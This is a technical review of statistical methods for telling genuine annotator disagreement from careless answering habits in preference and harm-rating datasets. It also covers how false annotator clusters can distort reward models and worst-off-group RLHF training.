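The separation also means that any problem MACE has with dissenters recurs within each group. If the groups are men and women, and the dissenters are outnumbered in both, NUTMEG will score them as badly as MACE does. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and say they assumed otherwise to focus on differences between groups.

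The researchers tested the model on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two possible labels. On some items, the groups had opposite true labels. The researchers varied the share of these divisive items from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%.

As the share of divisive items rose, Dawid–Skene, MACE and the other single-truth methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of those labels and remained about as accurate as the other methods on the majority's. Its competence estimates correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

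These correlations didn't differ significantly between the majority and the minority, but MACE could still have penalised the minority. Lowering every minority member's score by the same amount would leave the correlation within the minority unchanged. We would need to compare the groups' average scores to see whether this happened.

### How many labels does a minority need?

In a second simulation, 20% of the items were divisive and the average rate of spamming was 10%. NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover the minority's labels with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, and more than 15 when the minority made up 10%.

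A rough calculation explains most of this. With five labels per item, about 17% of items have no label from a 30% minority. NUTMEG estimates the missing labels from items on which the other group has the same label. Since the groups agree on 80% of items, these estimates should be right about 80% of the time. A single label from a minority member is right 95% of the time, because the member spams on 10% of items and half of those guesses are correct. Weighting the two rates by their share of items gives $0.17 \times 0.80 + 0.83 \times 0.95 \approx 92\%$. For a 10% minority, 59% of items have no minority label with five labels per item, and 21% still have none with 15.

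Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, which is more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone. This matters for preference data such as MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. If 20% of annotators shared a view, only 18% of pairs would have labels from two or more of them. NUTMEG can infer little about that group's competence from the other pairs, because none has two labels from the group to compare.

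NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare and underestimated it when disagreement was very common. If the only minority member who labelled an item was spamming, their label can look like the minority's opinion. So finding a few disagreements between two groups is weak evidence that they hold different views.

### Politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues then used POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' backgrounds, to train language models to predict how people rate politeness and offensiveness. They ran NUTMEG separately for groups based on gender, age, race and education, and trained a model to predict each group's labels. They compared the predictions with labels from annotators who were left out of the training data.

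For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original individual labels. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the offensiveness ratings didn't differ systematically between these groups. Most of the examples they read were highly subjective, such as encouraging messages that contained vulgar language.

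The politeness result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating competence. The model trained on NUTMEG's labels made a separate prediction for each group, while the models trained on majority votes and on MACE's labels made the same prediction for every group. A useful comparison would be a model trained on each group's own majority vote, which would account for the groups without estimating competence.

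### Using clusters as the groups

Ivey and colleagues suggest that NUTMEG could also use groups inferred from annotators' behaviour, but they didn't test this. They point to Vitsakis and colleagues' clustering method, which would need some adaptation because it can put a person in several clusters, whereas NUTMEG needs one group per person.

Clustering people by their answers and then using the same answers to measure competence makes guessers look competent. Suppose many people toss a coin for each of three yes/no items, and a method puts everyone who answered "yes" at least twice in one cluster. Members of that cluster answered "yes" to all three items or to all but one, so each item gets a "yes" from 75% of them. If "yes" is treated as the cluster's correct answer to every item, their estimated competence is $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$, although they all guessed. With more items the estimate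 falls, to about 0.27 with nine and 0.08 with 101. Researchers can avoid this error by forming the clusters on one half of the items and measuring competence on the other.

Holding out half of the items doesn't expose people who always answer "no", because they do the same on both halves. Suppose they form a cluster, and $m$ of them label each item. They all have competence $\theta$, and always choose "no" when they spam. If the group's true label is "no", they will certainly all answer "no". If it is "yes", they will all answer "no" only if they are all spamming. NUTMEG gives both labels a prior probability of one half, so:

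$$P(\text{all } m \text{ answer "no"}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^m$$

This equals 1 if $\theta = 0$ and 1/2 if $\theta = 1$. Over 100 items, the data are $2^{100}$ times more probable if everyone is a spammer. If the group were competent, the true label would have to be "no" 100 times in a row, which is very unlikely if both labels are equally common. The equal prior therefore gives some protection against treating a group of spammers as competent annotators with their own truth.

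The protection weakens as the number of spammers grows, because under the spam explanation they all share the same habit by coincidence. Suppose each person labels all 100 items, and a spammer's probability of clicking "no" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single spammer then clicks "no" every time with probability 1/101, and $S$ spammers all do so with probability $(1/101)^S$. The chance that a fully competent group has 100 true labels of "no" is $2^{-100}$, however many members it has.

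| People who always answer "no" | More probable explanation |
|---|---|
| 10 | all spammers, by a factor of about 10 billion |
| 15 | about equal |
| 20 | all competent, by a factor of about 10 billion |

This comparison is simplified because it treats every annotator as either fully competent or a constant spammer. A prior that made fixed clicking habits more common would also raise the number of spammers needed. But the model can still fit a large enough cluster of identical spammers as a highly competent group whose true answer is always "no".

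The danger is greater if the model also estimates how common each label is within a group, as Dawid–Skene does for a whole dataset. If the group's true label is "no" for a share $\pi$ of items, the probability becomes $\pi + (1-\pi)(1-\theta)^m$. With $\pi = 1$, this equals 1 for every $\theta$, so competence is not identifiable and the result depends on the prior. NUTMEG's usual prior wouldn't resolve this, because it favours competence values near 0 and near 1 equally.

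People who always choose the longer response are a harder case. If the longer response is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, a spammer's distribution $\xi_j$, which is the same for every pair, can't describe them. Suppose three of them judge each pair. The probability that they all choose the longer response is one half if they are competent and one eighth if they are spammers who choose A and B equally often. Over 100 pairs, their answers are $4^{100}$ times as likely if they are competent. NUTMEG would therefore score them as highly competent members of a group that truly prefers longer responses.

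### Which constraints would help?

One solution is to add a spam class whose answers can't depend on the item, like the careless class in Uglanova and colleagues' survey model. This class perfectly fits people who always answer "no", and it doesn't need a separate true answer for each of the 100 items. Any method that penalises extra parameters will therefore score it above a competent group for these people.

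If a dataset contains only responses to risky requests, the class would also include annotators who sincerely consider every response harmful, because they give the same answers as people who click "harmful" without reading.

Mueller and Veinott found one such group in the Senate votes. It contained 30 Democrats and took the unions' side on all 19 votes. Their model gave each group 19 parameters, one per vote. A spam class with a single fixed probability of voting with the unions would have fitted this group equally well with 18 fewer parameters. That would have improved the BIC by about $18 \times \ln 100 \approx 83$, but it would also have labelled the unions' most consistent supporters as spammers.

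A model can distinguish a strict group from spammers if the group's members agree on a few exceptions. Suppose they rate 95 of 100 responses harmful and all consider the same five harmless. A spam class can match the 95% rate but not the agreement on which five are harmless, and it gives each person's answers a probability of about 2 in a billion. If the group has its own truth, with both labels equally likely for each item, the answers of all its members together have a probability of $2^{-100}$. With four or more members, this is higher than their combined probability under the spam class. A spam class is therefore much safer to use when the dataset includes some responses that even strict annotators would call harmless.

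For models with several cultures, Anders and colleagues also suggest a prior that requires each culture's item values to vary by some minimum amount, which is meant to make meaningful clusters easier to find. No culture could then have the same value for every item, so someone who rates everything 90 would have to join another culture with an $a_j$ close to zero. A sincere group that considers everything equally harmful would also lose its own culture.

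Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, calculate each culture's values from the content of the items. A neural network represents each item as a list of numbers, and each culture has its own weights on those numbers. The model can therefore predict a culture's answer to an item that none of its members have seen, which would help with preference data, where most annotators judge different pairs. It also doesn't fix the number of cultures in advance. But if the numbers reflect the text's length, the model would still assign a culture to people who always choose the longer response, and would predict their answers very well.

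Ivey and colleagues avoid most of these problems by using groups that don't depend on the labels. People who always answer "no" are then likely to be spread across age groups or genders, where they can be detected by comparing their answers with those of other members. But demographic groups may not match the views that researchers want to find. A questionnaire about values could define more relevant groups, but people who click "no" throughout the annotation task may do the same in the questionnaire, which would put them in the same group again.

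## Which tests tell a value difference from a habit?

Each of the tests below can rule out at least one habit, but no single test can tell a value difference from a habit. Repeating items exposes guessers, reversing the order of the responses exposes people who pick by position, and matching the responses' lengths exposes those who pick by length. Members of a cluster that passes all of these tests may still have read the question differently from everyone else, so researchers also need to find out what the annotators thought they were judging.

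### Asking the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues define three checks with the same formula. Annotator $a$ answers every item $x$ in a set $X$ under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the score is the share of items with matching answers:

$$\text{Consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

The two conditions can differ in timing, response order or wording. On a 0–100 scale, two ratings can count as matching if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

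Repeating an item later exposes guessers, who give the same answer to a two-way choice only half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15–20 repeats per annotator, each at least 20 items after the original. In their example, repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If the test requires at least 15 matches out of 20, a guesser passes 2% of the time, and someone who repeats 90% of their choices passes 99% of the time. The test doesn't detect any stable habit, and a careful person can fail it on pairs where the two responses are about equally good.

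When researchers repeat an item, they can reverse the order of the two responses at no extra cost. An annotator who always picks the first response will then switch to the other response every time. One who guesses will also be inconsistent, but will pick the first response only about half the time. Careful annotators may also favor one position when they can't decide, so pairs with a clear difference are more informative.

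Rewording tests whether an annotator responds to the meaning or to particular words. The two versions have to mean the same thing, but even a small edit can change the question, as when "accurate" becomes "accurate and complete." Annotators who choose responses by position or length also pass this test, as long as the rewording changes neither.

### How inconsistent are annotators in practice?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in a newer dataset, *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated two similar items at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

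Both figures probably overstate the problem. The PluriHarms ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. Their appendix shows that in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged the prompts equivalent. In those pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version of it.

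In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so some of the other 71 may be inconsistent because the responses differed. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. But participants rated several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers that deserved different ratings.

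For a stricter test, the researchers kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude: the person has no opinion to report | 25 | a correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 | leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | an offer to move on from the topic of slavery, rated 90 and 59 | improve the question and interpret with caution |
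| Measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task | 4 | a response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | use for training |

The types are useful because they call for different remedies, but the counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they labelled all 18 cases with such content "no attitude". But an annotator might instead have rated the same greeting differently because better or worse answers appeared next to it. Because the researchers selected only ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the 44 cases can't show how often people rate identical responses consistently.

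### Does removing inconsistent annotators improve the verdicts?

The most striking result in the study is that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The measure behind this result doesn't use repeated items. For annotator $a$ and a theme $t$, such as self-harm or privacy, it is:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, chosen at random}}$$

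A low ratio means that an annotator gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, but the design of PluriHarms makes that doubtful. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the 150 prompts from these. Prompts on the same theme can therefore deserve very different ratings. An annotator who gives 90 to anything that mentions children has a ratio of zero for that theme, while one who reads closely and separates innocent questions from dangerous ones could have a ratio near 1, as could someone who guesses.

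The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissive judgements. Part of the link could instead come from how people use the scale, because someone who gives mostly ratings near 100 has little room to vary them.

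The researchers partly address this by dividing by each person's own expected variance, so someone who rates everything at random between 95 and 100 gets a ratio of about 1 rather than a low one. But the scale's upper limit still affects the ratio. If a lenient annotator rates five prompts on a harmful theme 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, and five other prompts 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, the ratio for the theme is 0.75. A stricter annotator rates every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The ratings for the theme become 60, 75, 90, 100 and 100, and the ratio falls to 0.54, so the stricter annotator looks more consistent without having read more carefully. The appendices describe no other control for how people use the scale.

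The size of the effect also needs correcting, because 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with ratings split at 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't say how many prompts the simulation included. If it included all 150, the 17 changes are 11.3% of verdicts, and 18.6% is close to the share for both counts combined (28 of 150). The figure would also fit 17 changes among about 91 prompts.

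Some flips are unsurprising because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a rise of a few points can push some of them past 50. A random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, and would make a good comparison. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the more consistent half gives better verdicts. If the permissive annotators hold a sincere minority view, the filter removes it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

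Simple consistency scores favour straightliners, who give every item the same answer. Someone who gives every item a rating of 100 will score perfectly on repeated, reordered and reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving annotators more weight in training if they score well on such checks, which could give a straightliner more influence than a careful annotator who sometimes wavers. They also propose checking how an annotator's ratings of related items correlate, but the correlation is undefined if the ratings never vary.

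Researchers should therefore also measure whether people's answers change when they ought to. PluriHarms included three clearly harmful prompts, which received an average rating of 92.0, and three clearly harmless ones, which averaged 6.6. A simple measure is the gap between a person's average ratings for the two kinds, which would be zero for someone who gives every prompt the same rating and about zero on average for someone who guesses at random.

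### Catching people who are consistent for the wrong reason

One test reverses the question by asking which response is worse instead of which is better. A careful annotator picks the other response, while someone who always clicks the first one picks it again and contradicts themselves. A straightliner who calls every pair a tie doesn't contradict themselves, because two equally good responses are also equally bad. Ratings expose straightliners more clearly, since a response shouldn't get 4 out of 5 for both "helpful" and "unhelpful". The test can also miss someone who reads the question but not the responses, and picks the longer one as better and the shorter one as worse. The change in the question should be easy to see, because a careful person who overlooks it will fail.

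When the two responses in a pair are matched for length, an annotator who chooses by length has to guess, call a tie or start reading. An annotator who reads carefully and disagrees with the majority about risky requests should still disagree. Length matching is less useful for clusters that seem to value detail, because equally long responses may also be equally detailed. Adding pairs in which a short response contains more information than a long, repetitive one helps with this. These tests still miss annotators who use another shortcut, such as choosing the response with more bullet points.

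Attention checks show whether someone read a particular instruction. Li and colleagues hid three among their prompts, each asking for a rating within a given range, and excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any. If each range were as wide as 40–60, someone clicking at random would pass all three about 1% of the time. But someone who rates everything 50 would pass every check whose range includes 50. For preference comparisons, a good check would put the shorter response second and ask people to choose it, since people who always choose the first response or the longer one would fail. Fleisig and colleagues note that honest annotators sometimes fail checks for innocent reasons, and passing one is only weak evidence that someone read everything else carefully.

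Response times are most useful for showing whether an annotator takes longer when there is more to read, though a slow annotator could also have left the page open or consulted a chatbot.

### Asking for reasons

Written reasons can show that an annotator noticed something other people missed. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study in which people label social media posts for harm and explain each label in at least 50 words. The researchers chose posts that someone from the targeted group might understand differently, not just find more upsetting. A good explanation could show whether a dissenter saw a second meaning or had a lower tolerance for the first.

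Annotators can easily invent reasons for their choices. Someone who always picks the longer response can write "more thorough" every time without reading anything, and any annotator can get a plausible 50-word explanation from a chatbot. Explanations are more convincing when they mention something specific in the response and help other people predict the annotator's choices on new pairs.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, went further and asked annotators to judge the reasons later. Four annotators labelled 500 items by whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could give an item more than one label, and they explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as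 an error if no one who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

One item says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and asks whether they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone later accepted this reasoning. A third annotator answered "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected their own explanation, so the label counts as an error. Two of the other annotators still thought the explanation made sense.

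By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items (14.7%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement came from labels that people still defended after a month.

The results also show that a label's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is an error. An earlier project collected labels from 100 crowd workers for each of these items. Among the 100 VariErr labels with the fewest crowd votes, only 35 were errors, and annotators still stood by the other 65. Approval from the other three VariErr annotators was a better guide, but even among the 100 labels with the least approval, only 47 were errors.

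This method finds slips well but is much worse at finding habits. Someone who sincerely believes that longer answers are better will still accept their own reasoning a month later. People may also change their minds because they have just read a persuasive alternative, in which case their first answer was a real opinion at the time.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data to find out where disagreement comes from. They modelled the log-odds that judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s explanation for item $j$:

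$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u_i + v_k + w_j + z_{ik}$$

The first three variable terms describe how convincing the annotator is, how generous the judge is and how easy the item is to agree on. The last, $z_{ik}$, describes whether this judge is especially likely to accept this annotator's explanations. The estimated standard deviations were 0.13 for annotators, 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items and 0.48 for annotator-judge pairs. Chew and colleagues take the 0.48 as evidence that some people interpret the items alike.

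They warn, however, that two annotators who share a shortcut, such as relying on how many words the two statements have in common, would produce the same pattern. Some of the apparent affinity may also be self-approval, because in 4 of the 16 combinations of the four annotators, people judge their own explanations.

A separate model of how often annotators rejected their own explanations implies that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of them, and one who is a standard deviation more self-critical or error-prone rejects about 21%. The number of errors someone admits to is therefore a poor measure of how careful they were.

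### Checking attitudes measured separately

If a cluster reflects values, its members should also differ from other people on a separate measure of those values. Li and colleagues measured their annotators' life values, moral concerns and empathy, along with their backgrounds. Thirteen traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

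Even the 2.3% may be mostly chance. Suppose a fifth of the variance comes from some people giving higher average ratings than others. With 100 annotators, we would expect 13 random numbers per person to explain 13/99 of that fifth, or 2.6% of the total. Ten of the 13 traits were statistically significant, but the model had no term for the individual annotator, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's traits.

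Questions about general values are also too imprecise to check a specific disagreement well, so it is better to ask annotators about the subject that divides them. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) asked 857 people how warm and competent they considered each of eight social groups, and compared these ratings with how they labelled posts mentioning each group. Someone who overuses the label "hateful" will do so for all eight groups, so this habit can't easily explain a link between ratings and labels that is specific to one group.

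The comparison still fails if the same habit affects both measurements. Asking about attitudes or identity before labelling could also influence the labels. In the control condition of *Activating the Annotator*, people describe their backgrounds only after labelling.

### What the tests predict for the five imaginary annotators

The five annotators from the beginning would respond to the nine tests as follows, assuming each behaves exactly as described. The order and length of the responses stay the same unless a test changes them.

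| Test | Careful dissenter | Guesser | First-picker | Straightliner | Length-chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | nearly always the same choice | same half the time | always the same | always a tie | always the same |
| Reverse the order | nearly always the same response | same half the time | always switches | always a tie | always the same response |
| Reword the item | mostly the same choice | same half the time | always the same | always a tie | always the same |
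| Ask which is worse | picks the other response | picks the other half the time | picks the first again | always a tie | picks the longer again, unless they read the question |
| Match the lengths | still disagrees on risky requests | still guesses | still picks the first | still a tie | guesses or calls a tie |
| Ask for the second, shorter response | passes | passes half the time | fails | fails | fails |
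| Time the answers | slower on longer texts | little change | little change | little change | little change |
| Ask for reasons | mentions specific content | vague | vague | vague | "more thorough" |
| Measure attitudes separately | linked to views on risk | no link | no link | no link, unless the survey shares the habit | no link to views on content |

Repeating, reversing and rewording items are the easiest tests to automate, but they can't distinguish between a careful dissenter and an annotator who chooses responses by length. Matching the lengths of the responses does distinguish between them, but someone has to find or write suitable responses.

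### Did everyone answer the same question?

Differential item functioning is a test from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. An item functions differently for two groups if people with the same overall level of the trait still answer it differently depending on their group. For yes/no judgements of harm, a simple version of the model is:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y_{ij}=\text{harmful}) = \alpha_j\theta_i + \beta_j + \gamma_j g_i$$

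Here $\theta_i$ is how strict person $i$ is in general, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly item $j$ depends on strictness, $\beta_j$ is how readily people call it harmful, and $g_i$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. $\gamma_j$ is the difference between the groups on item $j$ that general strictness doesn't explain, so it is zero if one group is just stricter about everything. Researchers fit the model with and without $\gamma_j$ and compare the fit. If $\gamma_j$ is zero, twice the difference in log-likelihood should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Researchers need a higher threshold when they test many items.

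*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) used a test of this kind on a seven-item survey about AI agents in online dating. Only one item functioned differently for men and women, and it was not one of the two behind the main gender gap, so the researchers could attribute that gap to attitudes rather than to the questions. Two items functioned differently between the two language versions. The model that did not account for this showed almost no difference between the language groups, because a real difference in attitudes and the difference in how the items worked had cancelled each other out.

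*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments targeting their own racial group. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns of hate speech ratings differed with annotators' age and personality, but cautions that these patterns don't directly reveal how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

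The same warning applies to annotator clusters. The test shows which items two groups differ on, and researchers then have to find out why. If a cluster disagrees with everyone else only about risky requests, those items will function differently for its members, whether they value caution more or understand "better" differently. The test is also circular if researchers use the same answers to form the clusters and to compare them.

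One way to tell a value difference from a habit is to ask more specific questions. Suppose two groups agree about how informative and how kind each response is, but one group calls the informative responses "helpful" and the other the kind ones. Researchers could then define the word, for example by asking which response would better solve the user's problem. If the groups now agree, they had been answering different questions. If they still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they understood the criteria.

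### How to examine one suspicious cluster

Suppose a method puts 30 of 200 annotators in a cluster, and the researchers are tempted to say that its members value thoroughness because they usually choose the longer response. They could check this as follows:

1. **Use the existing data.** For each member, count how often they chose the first response, the longer response and a tie. Form the clusters again on half of the items and see whether the same people stand out on the other half. This costs almost nothing and may settle the matter, for instance if every member always chose the first response.
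2. **Write down what each explanation predicts.** People who value thoroughness should prefer a short, informative response to a long, repetitive one. Length-choosers should do the opposite.
3. **Collect new answers.** Invite the 30 members and 30 other annotators, without telling anyone which group they are in. Give each person 20 repeated pairs in reverse order, 20 pairs with a short, informative response and a long, repetitive one, 10 pairs of equal length and 10 pairs that ask which response is worse. At 50 cents per answer, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, this costs $1,800 plus the time needed to write the responses.
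4. **Score people individually.** A cluster can contain both sincere annotators and length-choosers, and an average would hide this.
5. **Ask for reasons.** Members who pass explain their choices on 10 pairs and judge the anonymised explanations a month later. At the pace of the VariErr annotators, this takes about 50 minutes per person. At $15 an hour, the rate Li and colleagues paid, it costs up to $370.
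6. **Define the question more precisely.** Repeat some of the disputed pairs with a specific criterion. If the disagreement disappears, rewrite the instructions.
7. **Form the clusters again without the members who failed.** If the cluster disappears, treat it as a habit. If it remains, describe it only in terms that the new answers support.

A higher cutoff in step 4 excludes more guessers but also more people who really prefer informative responses. Suppose members pass if they choose the informative response in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. A length-chooser never passes and a guesser passes 2% of the time, but someone who really prefers informative responses and chooses them 80% of the time fails one time in five. Lowering the cutoff to 13 reduces those failures to 3% but lets 13% of guessers through. The repeated pairs should catch most of those guessers, so the lower cutoff is probably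 better here. Uglanova and colleagues warn that small changes in such cutoffs can greatly change how many people are classified as careless, so the researchers should report results for several cutoffs.

Some errors will remain after these tests. An annotator who copies a chatbot's answers could pass nearly every test, because those answers would depend on the responses being compared, be fairly consistent and come with good reasons. Careful people may also be more likely to accept the invitation to the follow-up, which would make the cluster look more sincere than it is. And someone who reads closely during a short follow-up may have skimmed hundreds of pairs in the original project, so passing the tests doesn't show that their earlier answers were careful.

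These tests are impossible if the dataset is anonymous or the annotators can no longer be reached, so it is easier to build them in from the start. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeated items add 5–10% to a project's cost, and that repeated and reworded items together add 15–25%. Full retests, interviews and tests of differential item functioning add 50% or more.

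## What happens when a model is trained on a false cluster?

A false cluster, one that reflects an answering habit instead of a shared view, does the most damage when developers train a model to do as well as possible for its worst-off group, because even a tiny cluster can decide the outcome. When developers train on the average over annotators, the damage depends on the cluster's size. When they train a separate model for each group, the damage falls mainly on the people in the cluster. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real minority as noise, which leaves that minority with a model trained on other people's answers.

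### A choice between three policies

Suppose a developer has to choose between three policies, which are versions of a language model trained in different ways. The annotators consist of a majority (70%), a real minority (20%) and a cluster that formed because its members share a habit, such as always choosing the longer response (10%). Each group has its own reward model, which gives each policy an average reward:

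| Policy | Majority | Minority | Habit-based cluster | Average | Lowest of the two real groups | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

P has the highest average, and it would still win without the habit-based cluster, by 0.77 to Q's 0.60.

A developer who wants the best outcome for the worst-off group would choose Q when considering only the real groups. Adding the habit-based cluster changes the choice to R, which is worse than Q for both the majority and the minority. The people in the cluster may not benefit either, because their reward of 0.5 measures how well R matches their clicks, not how much they would like R's answers.

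Mixing the policies doesn't solve this. The mixture that is best for the worst-off of the three groups uses R 80% of the time and Q 20%. It gives the majority 0.52 and the minority 0.44, and both would still be better off with Q alone.

### Training on the average

If the majority and minority kept their sizes relative to each other, the habit-based cluster would have to grow to about 42% of the annotators before R had the highest average. Averaging is therefore fairly safe when the other annotators have clear preferences.

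A small cluster can still matter where they don't. Suppose 10% of annotators always choose the longer response and the rest are evenly split. The longer response wins 55% of comparisons, which gives it a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.2. Developers usually train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the best possible trained model, then:

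$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}$$

If the original model was equally likely to give either response and $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained model gives the longer one 88% of the time, so a habit shared by a tenth of the annotators has become the model's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues list this amplification of reward errors among the most important open problems in the statistics of learning from human feedback.

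### Training a separate model for each group

With three separate models, the majority gets P, the minority gets Q and the habit-based cluster gets R, so the majority and minority lose nothing. But if the people in the habit-based cluster actually like the same answers as the majority, they get a policy worth 0.5 to them instead of 0.9. So does any new user whom the system places in that cluster after a few choices.

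A false cluster can also harm people outside it if the developer can afford only two models. A clustering method might then separate the length-choosers from everyone else, since separating annotators by a habit can improve prediction more than separating them by a considered preference. The minority would share a model with the majority and get P, which is worth 0.3 to them instead of 0.6.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested group-specific training on simulated robots. The 30 simulated users labelled movements as good or bad, and differed in how much they valued qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Training three or five policies generally served the users better than training one for everyone or one for each user. This remained largely true after the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But they applied this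 noise to all users, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only some users share an answering habit.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced worst-off-group training for language models because a single reward model can predict a smaller group's choices poorly. When two simulated groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. This fell to 42% when the first group outnumbered the second ten to one.

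Their method clusters the annotators, fits a reward function $r_k$ to each group, and looks for the policy that solves:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

$D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. At each step, the method calculates every group's average reward and updates the policy to raise the lowest one. If a different group then has the lowest average, the next update raises that group's reward instead.

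In the first experiment, a small model, GPT-2, wrote film reviews for a simulated majority (80%) that preferred positive reviews and a minority (20%) that preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while the new method led to reviews that were both positive and short. The simulated minority chose the shorter text, as would an annotator who habitually picks shorter answers. So the experiment shows that the method can serve a small group's pattern of choices, whether that pattern comes from a value or a habit.

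Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a larger model on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 to play annotators with different preferences. For one minority, the new method beat the original model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for training with a single reward model when that minority was outnumbered ten to one. Results for two other pairs of groups were similar. None of the experiments included annotators who guessed or a third group with an answering habit.

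Which group counts as worst off also depends on an arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change its predicted choices. If we add 0.4 to the habit-based cluster's rewards, they become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and Q is again the best policy for the worst-off group. Developers can set a common zero point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the original model, but the result then depends on the zero point they chose.

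Guessers cause a different problem. Their reward model gives every response about the same score, so no policy can improve their outcome. If that score is 0.1, the lowest reward is 0.1 under P, Q and R, and the worst-off rule doesn't favour any of them. Every training update would target the guessers' reward, so the only effective pull would be back towards the original model.

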